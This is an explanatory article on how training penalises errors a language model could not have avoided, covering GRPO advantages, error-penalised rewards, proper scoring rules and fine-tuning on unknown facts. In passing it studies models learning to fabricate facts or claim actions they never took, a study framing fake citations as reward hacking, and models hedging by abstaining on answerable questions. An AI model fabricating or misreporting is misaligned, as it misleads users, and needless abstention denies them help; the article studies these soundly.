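# Training penalties for errors a model could not have avoided

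## What is an unavoidable error, and how does training penalise it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns partly from penalties. When its answer differs from the one its trainers wanted, training adjusts the model to make the wanted answer more likely. Sometimes, though, the model had no way to know the wanted answer. Suppose a training set asks for the birthday of a private person, and that date appears nowhere in the text the model has processed. A guess will match the answer key about once in 365 tries, and the other 364 count as errors. Such an error is *unavoidable* because, with the knowledge and tools it had at that point in training, the model could have prevented it only by declining to answer.

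Penalising a model for getting strangers' birthdays wrong might teach it to admit that it doesn't know them, which would be welcome. It might instead teach the model to invent dates more readily, to refuse questions about Einstein's birthday as well, or to report a confidence that has little to do with how often it is right. Models do invent dates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

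### How each stage of training penalises an error

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text. The penalty for each prediction, called the *loss*, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. The loss is close to zero if the model was nearly certain of that word, and about 5.9 if it gave the word a probability of 1 in 365. No label marks any sentence as true or false. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its sources.

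Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same loss to a smaller set of prompts with target answers written by people or other models. If the question is about the stranger's birthday and the target is 12 March, the loss is high because the model spreads its probability over the whole calendar, and it falls only as 12 March gains probability. The model gives no answer of its own at this stage, so it is not being penalised for a wrong guess, and it could not lower the loss with "I don't know" unless the trainers had written that as the target. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematical model from DeepSeek, compares training methods and assigns supervised fine-tuning a constant weight of 1, so a target the model could never have known gets the same weight as any other.

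Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it produces itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now standard for mathematics and programming, an automatic check compares each answer with a key or runs it through a test. The usual reward is binary, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The effect of a reward on the model depends on the *advantage*, which *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) defines as the expected gain in reward from one action over an action drawn from the model's current behaviour. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely. A penalty here means a reward below the average for the model's responses, so a reward of 0 can be a penalty.

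Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, estimates the advantage by sampling a group of G responses to one prompt and comparing their rewards:

advantage of a response = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

This division is called *group normalisation*. Every word of a response receives the same advantage, so sound reasoning that ends in an unlucky guess is penalised along with the guess. The table shows the advantages of four responses to the birthday question, one of them right by luck, first under the binary reward and then under a reward that also subtracts a point for errors.

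| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Reward with errors at −1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 March" (a lucky hit) | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| "4 July" | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "30 September" | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

With the binary reward, the group has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, and the admission of ignorance receives the same penalty as each of the two false dates. If errors lose a point, the admission scores higher than the false dates.

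If all four guesses are wrong, the binary reward gives four zeros, so the mean and every advantage are 0. The algebra in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) extends this to any group with identical rewards. The question then contributes nothing to the update, even though the check has worked properly. Four guesses spread evenly over the calendar all miss about 99 times in 100. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, which raises the chance of at least one hit to 16%. A lone hit among 64 earns an advantage of +7.9, and each miss gets −0.13. Under standard GRPO, a question about a stranger's birthday therefore rarely changes the model, and when it does, it moves the model towards a lucky guess. More generally, according to a theorem in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the size of a question's update depends on the standard deviation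 of its rewards, which peaks when the model is right half the time.

Other algorithms treat the hopeless question differently, so whether a model is penalised for failing it can depend on which one is used. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) subtracts a second model's forecast of the reward from each reward, so a wrong answer is penalised most where success looked likely. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving +1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one, whatever the rest of the group did, which puts the full penalty on all four failed guesses. Among the GRPO variants that *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys, DAPO replaces uniform groups with fresh samples, GRESO skips prompts that seem likely to produce them, and RL-ZVP calculates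 a non-zero advantage from the model's uncertainty over individual words.

### Four sources of unavoidable error

The stranger's birthday is a case of **missing knowledge**. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining produces such errors even when the training text contains no falsehoods. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for any given person. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate the share not yet seen.

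Researchers can also measure missing knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put factual questions to Google's PaLM 2-S under ten different prompts, taking the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as Unknown, as happened for 36% of their question set. For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model produced Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, use a sliding scale instead, counting the wrong answers among 12 samples. They call a question *unfamiliar* if it is beyond what the model learned in pretraining.

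Even a model with full knowledge would make some errors because of **chance outcomes**. Bereket and Leskovec trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to forecast whether disturbing a given gene would have a strong effect on a given trait of a cell. They based the reward on real laboratory results, which vary at random. They also built an artificial version with 20 categories of question, each with its own fixed rate of "yes" answers. Where that rate is 70%, a model with full knowledge will still be wrong three times in ten if it must answer yes or no. It is also penalised if it can forecast 70% instead, because the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. That forecast is perfect, but it scores −0.36 on a "yes" and −1.20 on a "no".

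**Wrong labels** are another source of unavoidable error. A model can give a correct answer and still lose the reward because the answer key, or the check that applies it, is faulty. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined BIRD, a collection of plain-language questions paired with database queries. They drew 600 training items at random and had to correct 372 of them, or 62%. In mathematical data, they found keys that listed only one of several valid answers and checks that failed to recognise the same answer in another format.

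The remaining source of unavoidable error is **impossible or underspecified tasks**. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making it vague. In one problem, someone erases a number from a run of consecutive positive integers, the rest average 35 and 7/17, and the solver must name the erased number. The original stated that the run begins with 1. Without that fact, the erased number could be 37, from the run 27 to 44, or 21, from the run 18 to 52. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Other tasks, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, have an answer that no feasible computation will find.

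The sources of unavoidable error overlap in practice. Song and colleagues checked by hand a sample of problems that o3-mini had altered to make them impossible, and found that about 87% of the alterations were correct. If an altered problem still has a solution, its "impossible" label is wrong, and a model that solves it gets no reward.

### Unavoidable for which model, and when?

Whether an error was avoidable depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The text reaches the model in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and reliably finds one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues suppose, the difference lies in what each can do with it. A search tool would similarly make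 errors avoidable for any birthday that someone has published.

Whether an error is avoidable also depends on when in training it occurs. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on a mixture of facts it could already recall and facts it couldn't. The model learned the new facts much more slowly, and when it did best on held-out questions it had learned only a small fraction of them. After 50 passes through the data it reproduced every one. So a wrong answer that the model could not have avoided on the first pass was avoidable by the last.

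A model cannot know a stranger's birthday, but it can say "I don't know" instead of giving a false one. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues hold that fabrication is inevitable only in base models. How well abstaining works depends on the source of the error. For the blackboard problem, "I don't know" is the correct response. For the gene experiment, a probability would be more useful, and where the answer key is wrong, abstaining throws away a right answer. A model that abstains can still be penalised, as the binary column of the table shows. Kang and colleagues found that their models learned to guess at unfamiliar questions when abstaining was penalised as much as an error, and to abstain when it carried no penalty.

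### Three feared lessons

*Fabrication* means stating a specific falsehood as fact, or claiming an action the model never took, such as running a test. *Hedging* means abstaining or qualifying an answer more often than the model's chance of being right warrants. For example, a model is hedging if it replies "I don't know" to a question it would get right nine times in ten, though the same reply would be accurate if it were asked for a stranger's birthday.

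*Miscalibration* is a mismatch, in either direction, between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual example, from the statistician Philip Dawid, is a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Bereket and Leskovec measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort forecasts into ten bins, take the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the actual frequency, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. A low value does not prove knowledge, because a forecaster who gave the yearly average chance of rain every morning would also score well.

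A penalty that discourages one of these habits can encourage another. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. Training that shifted a model from the first pattern to the second would remove about two-thirds of its false answers. It would also teach hedging if the model could have correctly answered many of the questions it now abstained on. The two-point difference in accuracy suggests there were few such questions, but comparing two different models can't confirm this.

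A model can also hedge without being miscalibrated. It may correctly estimate that it has a 90% chance of being right and still refuse to answer.

The conflict between avoiding fabrication and being calibrated is sharper. A base model that gives every date a probability of about 1 in 365 of being a stranger's birthday represents its uncertainty correctly, but it still outputs a date. Kalai and colleagues conclude, conversely, that models which have stopped fabricating "should be poorly calibrated", because a model that answers "I don't know" no longer reproduces the frequencies of its training text. However, their definition of calibration concerns the probability with which a model produces a given text, not the confidence it states. A model can decline to name the stranger's birthday, put the chance of any particular date at 1 in 365 when pressed, and be perfectly calibrated in its stated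 confidence.

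## What should such a penalty teach, in theory?

What a penalty teaches depends on which responses the trainers score and how many points each one gets. To compare scoring schemes, suppose a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, has an accurate estimate of p, and gives the response with the highest average score. Training often falls short of this optimum, but the optimum shows which behavior each scheme encourages.

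### Three ways to score a question

Under the binary reward, an answer scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. For the stranger's birthday, where p is 1/365, a guess scores about +0.003 on average, which is a tiny incentive, but no penalty for wrong answers offsets it.

The *error-penalised reward* gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its average reward is p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds the *abstention threshold*, λ/(1+λ). The table shows the average reward for answering at different penalties.

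| Chance of being right | λ = 0 (binary) | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| *Abstention threshold* | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

A very small penalty is enough to deter a blind guess at a birthday. The guess no longer raises the expected score once the penalty λ reaches 1/364 of a point.

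C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. If an error incurs a loss of 1 and a rejection incurs a smaller loss c, the system should classify only if its most probable class has a probability above 1 − c. Setting c to 1/(1+λ) gives the threshold above. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes, which therefore also covers a choice among 365 dates.

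A model can follow Chow's rule without estimating p precisely. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for rejection is 0.2, so the model should answer whenever p is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. The error-penalised reward therefore gives a model no incentive to distinguish those two probabilities, and a model could abstain perfectly while stating badly calibrated confidence. Its estimate must still fall on the correct side of the threshold, and Chow's proof of optimality assumes exact knowledge of the probabilities, as Fumera, Roli and Giacinto point out. At λ = 1, a model that estimates a 60% chance of guessing a birthday correctly will guess, losing 0.99 points on average each time, until training corrects either the estimate or the tendency to guess.

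Trainers who want accurate confidence can score the confidence itself. A scoring rule is *proper*, in the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. One strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. As a reward it is −(c − y)², where c now stands for the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

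expected score = −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the penalty for misjudging the probability, and it disappears when c equals p. The second is the penalty due to chance, and no choice of c changes it. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. A model that forecasts 70% loses 0.21 points on average, all of it unavoidable. A model that forecasts 90% loses 0.25, and only the extra 0.04 creates an incentive to change the forecast.

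Bad luck still changes the model's confidence on individual questions. At a stated confidence of 70%, the slope of the Brier score pushes the confidence up by 0.6 after each hit and down by 1.4 after each miss. Hits come seven times in ten, so the upward and downward pushes each average 0.42 per question and cancel out. The penalties for unlucky misses therefore help hold the confidence at 70%. If the trainers excused those misses because the model could not have foreseen them, only the upward pushes would remain, and the confidence would climb towards 100%.

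The Brier score can reward a deliberately wrong answer if the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Asked for the stranger's birthday, it could reply "31 February, confidence 0%" and get a perfect score of 0, while a real date with a confidence of 1/365 loses about 0.003 on average. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about calibration error, which is zero for a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. An extra point for each correct answer fixes this. The expected score becomes p² − (c − p)², which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and sets its confidence, c, to that answer's true chance of being right, p. The model then signals ignorance with a low confidence instead of a refusal.

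### When the penalty cancels

GRPO compares the responses to a prompt with one another, which removes any penalty that they all share. If the check deducts k points from every response, the mean of the group also falls by k:

(reward − k) − (mean − k) = reward − mean

The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage does too. Deducting a point from each of the four responses to the birthday question changes the rewards from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0, −1, −1 and −1. The lucky "12 March" still gets an advantage of +1.73, and the others still get −0.58. So if a task is impossible and the check fails every response, including an honest admission, the model learns nothing about that task from the failure.

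On average, this holds even without subtracting the mean. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so training cannot make every response less likely. If each failure earned a fixed −1, an update would lower the probability of the sampled dates and raise the probability of the others. Over many samples, these effects average out to zero. Subtracting the mean also removes the noise from individual updates.

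Supervised fine-tuning has one target and no group, so the penalty does not cancel. Across many strangers, the loss should also teach something more general than individual dates, because it is the negative of the logarithmic score, another strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose that 90% of the targets for such questions are dates and 10% are "I don't know". A model then minimizes its expected loss on a new stranger by abstaining with probability 10% and spreading the other 90% evenly over the calendar. Kalai and colleagues construct such a model in one of their proofs; its probabilities are calibrated, and it names a date nine times in ten.

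The cancellation also doesn't protect a prompt from updates made on other prompts, because GRPO calculates advantages separately for each prompt but applies all the updates to the same parameters. On a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, the binary reward makes answering more likely and "I don't know" less likely. That change can carry over to the stranger's birthday, where four wrong guesses produce zero advantage and so do not counteract it. The model could then learn to fabricate birthdays without ever earning a reward for one.

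The penalty does not cancel if only some responses receive it. Suppose that λ is 1 and that, of 64 responses to the birthday question, 63 give false dates and one is "I don't know". The abstention gets an advantage of +7.9 and each false date gets −0.13, the same as one lucky guess and 63 wrong ones would get under the binary reward. The penalty now pushes the model towards abstaining and, because the model uses the same parameters for other questions, may also do so on questions it could have answered.

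Chow's rule does not account for group normalisation. In a group that contains only errors and abstentions, the reward differences and the standard deviation are both proportional to λ, so λ cancels out of the advantages. If λ is a thousandth of a point, a birthday guess is worth about +0.002 on average, and the best response is to guess. Yet 99% of groups of four contain no correct guess, and those with both false dates and abstentions will push the model towards abstaining as strongly as if λ were 9.

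### Where the falsehoods come from

Rewards can only act on answers that the model already produces. Kalai and colleagues combine the argument about scoring with a theory of why pretraining produces false answers. They connect generating valid text to a task that looks easier, judging whether a given text is valid.

Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. An item counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise as false. With V for the number of valid statements, the theorem is

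rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged items − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to items above the cut-off and the total the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

The proof handles the two kinds of misjudgement separately. Each falsehood above the cut-off makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model outputs it with probability above 1/E, at least twice as much. A true statement below the cut-off has too little probability. If the model is calibrated, items below the cut-off have the same total probability in the model as in the training distribution. True statements can account for at most V/E of that total, so falsehoods make up the rest. For birthdays that the training text never mentions,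 the model can only guess, so it misjudges about half the items and the formula gives a false-output rate near 100%.

The bound from facts seen only once follows from a further trick. The model cannot depend on a birthday that it never saw, so the proof can treat that date as drawn at random after training has finished. Any judgement about it is then wrong half the time on average. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

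rate of false output ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The corrections matter for small samples. If s is 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million, before subtracting δ. The bound cannot be improved much, because the model constructed in the proof is calibrated and has an error rate of at most about s.

These results are theorems, but they concern calibrated models, and the second bound concerns only facts with no pattern. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors and satisfies the first inequality because its δ is large. The second bound also doesn't explain every fabrication. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though people usually mention a book or article in several places, which should keep s low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how neural networks store such facts, since a plain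 database of titles would be more reliable.

If every question has exactly one valid response and abstaining is not it, the inequality holds without δ. An example is an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of..." and the same sentence about a man, it makes the same predictions for both because the last two words are identical. It therefore chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, whether or not it is calibrated.

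### Does accuracy scoring keep models guessing?

Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scoring works against this, and they prove a general version of the calculation for the binary reward. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to possible answer keys, at least one answer has some chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best response. They call the proof trivial. More contentiously, they claim that developers select data, methods and models by their accuracy on leaderboards, so guessing survives even when a technique for reducing it exists.

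To support that claim, they examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" may score below a partly false answer.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring by accuracy would deter developers from adopting a simple way to reduce errors. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models they tried, but it also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 36% for xAI's Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When scoring subtracted a point for each error, the same method raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21.

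They propose an *open rubric*, which states the scoring rule in the question. The rule can deduct t/(1−t) points for an error or give t points for abstaining. Either way, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. If t is 75%, an error loses three points or abstaining earns three-quarters of a point. Some exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties and told candidates about them. Stating the threshold lets one model do best under every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, a cautious model will score higher than a bold one under some penalties and lower under others.

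With the rubric stated, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. In a separate comparison, stating the rubric changed behaviour substantially without any retraining. With no rubric, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions and got 16.0% right, compared with 20.6% for o4-mini. Under a rubric that gave no points for abstaining, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Even with the rubric stated, however, models did not judge their own knowledge well. Without the remedy, all four models in the main experiment scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

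These experiments changed the prompts of already trained models, so they show what a scoreboard rewards, not what training on the same scores would produce. The survey documents how benchmarks award points but does not trace any developer's decision to that scoring. In the plain-language companion, Kalai and colleagues say evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In the later article, they concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, which makes tests without one more realistic.

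### Published objections

Kalai and colleagues hold that a model can avoid fabrication by abstaining. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue instead that fabrication is mathematically inevitable. Their first proof lists every possible model and every possible question, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, and so on down the list, so every model is wrong at least once. But the proof counts any mismatch as a hallucination, even if the model's output is "I don't know". Another of their proofs uses the Halting Problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can answer in every case. This proof allows the model to answer only "yes" or "no". The proofs establish that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept, but not that a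 model must state falsehoods when it could decline to answer. Both groups list binary grading among the causes of fabrication.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of fabrication, a model's inability to retrieve the fact and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them empirically. The study presents itself as an experimental complement to their theory, not a correction. It compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model's ability to answer is nearly the same for both, but an honest response looks different, so it is hard to attribute a difference in behaviour to missing knowledge alone.

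## Does fine-tuning on facts a model does not know make it fabricate?

Trainers usually choose the target answers for supervised fine-tuning without checking whether the model already knows them. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that this teaches models to make things up. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as a web of facts and fine-tuning as teaching it how to use them. If the model already links *Star Wars* to science fiction, training it to answer a question about the film's genre teaches it to report what it knows. If it has never come across the title of the spin-off about Han Solo, training it to answer "Solo" teaches it to name a film when it doesn't know the answer.

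Yoav Goldberg argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) that a model can learn to produce an answer it doesn't know in two ways. It can memorise the answer, such as one stranger's birthday, which does little harm. Or it can learn to answer any question about a stranger's birthday with a date. Trainers want fine-tuning to generalise, but in this case a model that generalises will make up birthdays. Goldberg concluded that trainers need reinforcement learning, in which made-up answers mostly score badly, because they cannot see what a model knows. He suggested a version of the error-penalised reward.

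Leo Gao described the underlying problem in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A model that imitates a better-informed person has to guess the facts that only the person knew, then act as confidently as if it had known them. Conversely, a model that knows more than the person it imitates can learn to act as if it knew less.

Some readers of Goldberg's post were unconvinced. One pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which supervised fine-tuning had made the base models hallucinate less. Another asked what would happen if fine-tuning updated all of a model's weights. The model might then learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have in pretraining, instead of guessing.

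### What unknown facts did to known ones

Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture by varying how many of the facts in a fine-tuning set were new to PaLM 2-S. They defined one Unknown class and three classes of known fact. For example, PaLM 2-S always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, but it gave the capital of Toledo District as Punta Gorda under some prompts and Belmopan under others.

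They kept the size of the training set fixed and tested each model on separate questions, so that it had to rely on what it learned in pretraining. They evaluated each model after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when its accuracy on a development set peaked, and again after 50 passes, when it reproduced every target. The table shows the results for a model trained only on Unknown facts.

| Class of test question | Recall before fine-tuning | Share of question set | Accuracy at early stop | Accuracy after 50 passes |
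|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | top answer right under all ten prompts | 24% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| MaybeKnown | top answer right under some prompts | 23% | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | right only in some random samples | 17% | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | never right | 36% | 0.6% | 3.2% |

After 50 passes, the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong. A model trained for just as long on HighlyKnown facts got fewer than 2% of them wrong, so the length of training alone does not explain the first model's high error rate.

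When Gekhman and colleagues mixed known and unknown facts, accuracy fell as the unknown share rose. To test whether this was only because the model had fewer useful examples to learn from, they deleted the unknown examples from each mixture and trained on the rest. With early stopping, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes, the models trained without them did better, and the gap widened with the share of unknown facts in the original mixture.

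A linear formula describes the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. With that mixture, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes.

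Gekhman and colleagues use these drops in accuracy to measure hallucination. Apart from one variant trained to say "I don't know", their models answered every question, so each lost right answer became a false one. But this measure is of little use for questions like the stranger's birthday, because a model that never knew the answer will be wrong before and after fine-tuning, whether or not it has become more likely to guess.

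Gekhman and colleagues did find a hint that the model had learned a general habit. The damage extended to seven kinds of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. The coefficient for unknown facts was smaller on these questions, at −3.0, but the linear pattern was even clearer. They took this to support the view that the model was learning to give answers without grounds.

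Another variant trained the model to abstain by replacing the target answer for every Unknown example with "I don't know". With early stopping, this model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers from 43% to about 36%. Relabelling prevented many more wrong answers than right ones, but it also taught the model to abstain on some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered, which was still 61.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

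The experiments used a single model. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, sorted facts into the same four classes for Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B but fine-tuned the models only on MaybeKnown facts. Afterward, 9% of Qwen2's HighlyKnown facts had dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown, compared with 1% of LLaMA3's. Some of this change is noise from re-sorting the facts, but a repeat test of the original models indicated that fine-tuning caused much of it. A model can therefore lose facts even when it is not trained on any that are wholly unknown to it.

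### Confident errors before fine-tuning

Models can also become overconfident about people who were not in their training data without any fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had a birthdate, a birthplace, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a home city. The biographies always give the name and the type of fact before the fact itself, so the loss on the words stating the fact measures what the model has learned about the person.

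A model with no knowledge of individuals minimizes its loss by assigning each birthplace a probability equal to its frequency in the population. That loss serves as a baseline. If a model's loss is below the baseline on people it has seen, it has learned something about them. Its loss can also be above the baseline on people it has never seen, which means that it is putting too much probability on particular wrong answers.

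The models first learned the overall frequencies, stayed at the baseline for a while, and then began to learn about individuals. Shortly after that, their loss on 16,000 people they had never seen rose above the baseline, which means they had become overconfident about these people. They were still less confident about them than about people they had seen, so their probabilities contained some information about what they did not know.

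This result limits what the conjecture needs to explain. Even before fine-tuning, a model may tend to make confident errors about people it hasn't learned about, because learning to recall facts about some people changes its predictions about others.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new people. Within a few hundred steps, performance on the original population collapsed, although the models had learned very little about the new people. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies from the original population helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop. When the fine-tuning data instead covered people whom a model had seen only rarely, this collapse did not occur, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

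To locate the damage, they examined the model's two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers hold many of the associations between names and facts. The attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning. A toy network with no attention layers, trained to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values, also lost old pairs when it learned new ones. The toy network had to choose one of the 30 values every time, so old associations can evidently be lost without a network becoming readier to answer.

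In the biography experiment, most of the damage came before the model had learned much about the new people, whereas in the other study PaLM 2-S lost accuracy as it learned the new facts. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that initial overconfidence matters because a model that is confidently wrong about the new people needs many steps of correction, which degrade its existing knowledge.

### New facts that interfere with old ones

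*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) develops interference into a rival explanation. Zorik Gekhman also led the original experiment. The paper defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, which makes it a kind of forgetting.

They first repeated the original finding on newer models. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Its accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, scored 11 or 12 points lower when trained with the unknown facts than without them.

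To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same question wording and pool of countries. The model learned every new fact, but its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places and by at most 4 with a million codes. If the cause were a lack of capacity for facts, the codes should have done similar damage.

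They also tested mixtures, made by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with fragments of code. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 places of each kind.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
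|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Changing the answers instead of the names had little effect. With a million name-like places, the loss was 38 to 41 points whether the "countries" were real, invented or random codes.

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with an *associative memory*, a store that retrieves an answer by matching the question's subject against the subjects already in it. The network represents each subject x, such as Milan, by a list of d numbers called its key, k_x, and each answer y, such as Italy, by another list, u_y. The memory, W, adds up the products of answers and keys for all stored facts. The model gives the answer with the highest score, where

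score of y for x = u_y · W k_x

If no two keys overlapped, each subject would retrieve only its own answer. Real keys do overlap, so a change to one fact leaks into others. To a first approximation, a training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the scores for Milan by

change in score of y = η × [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

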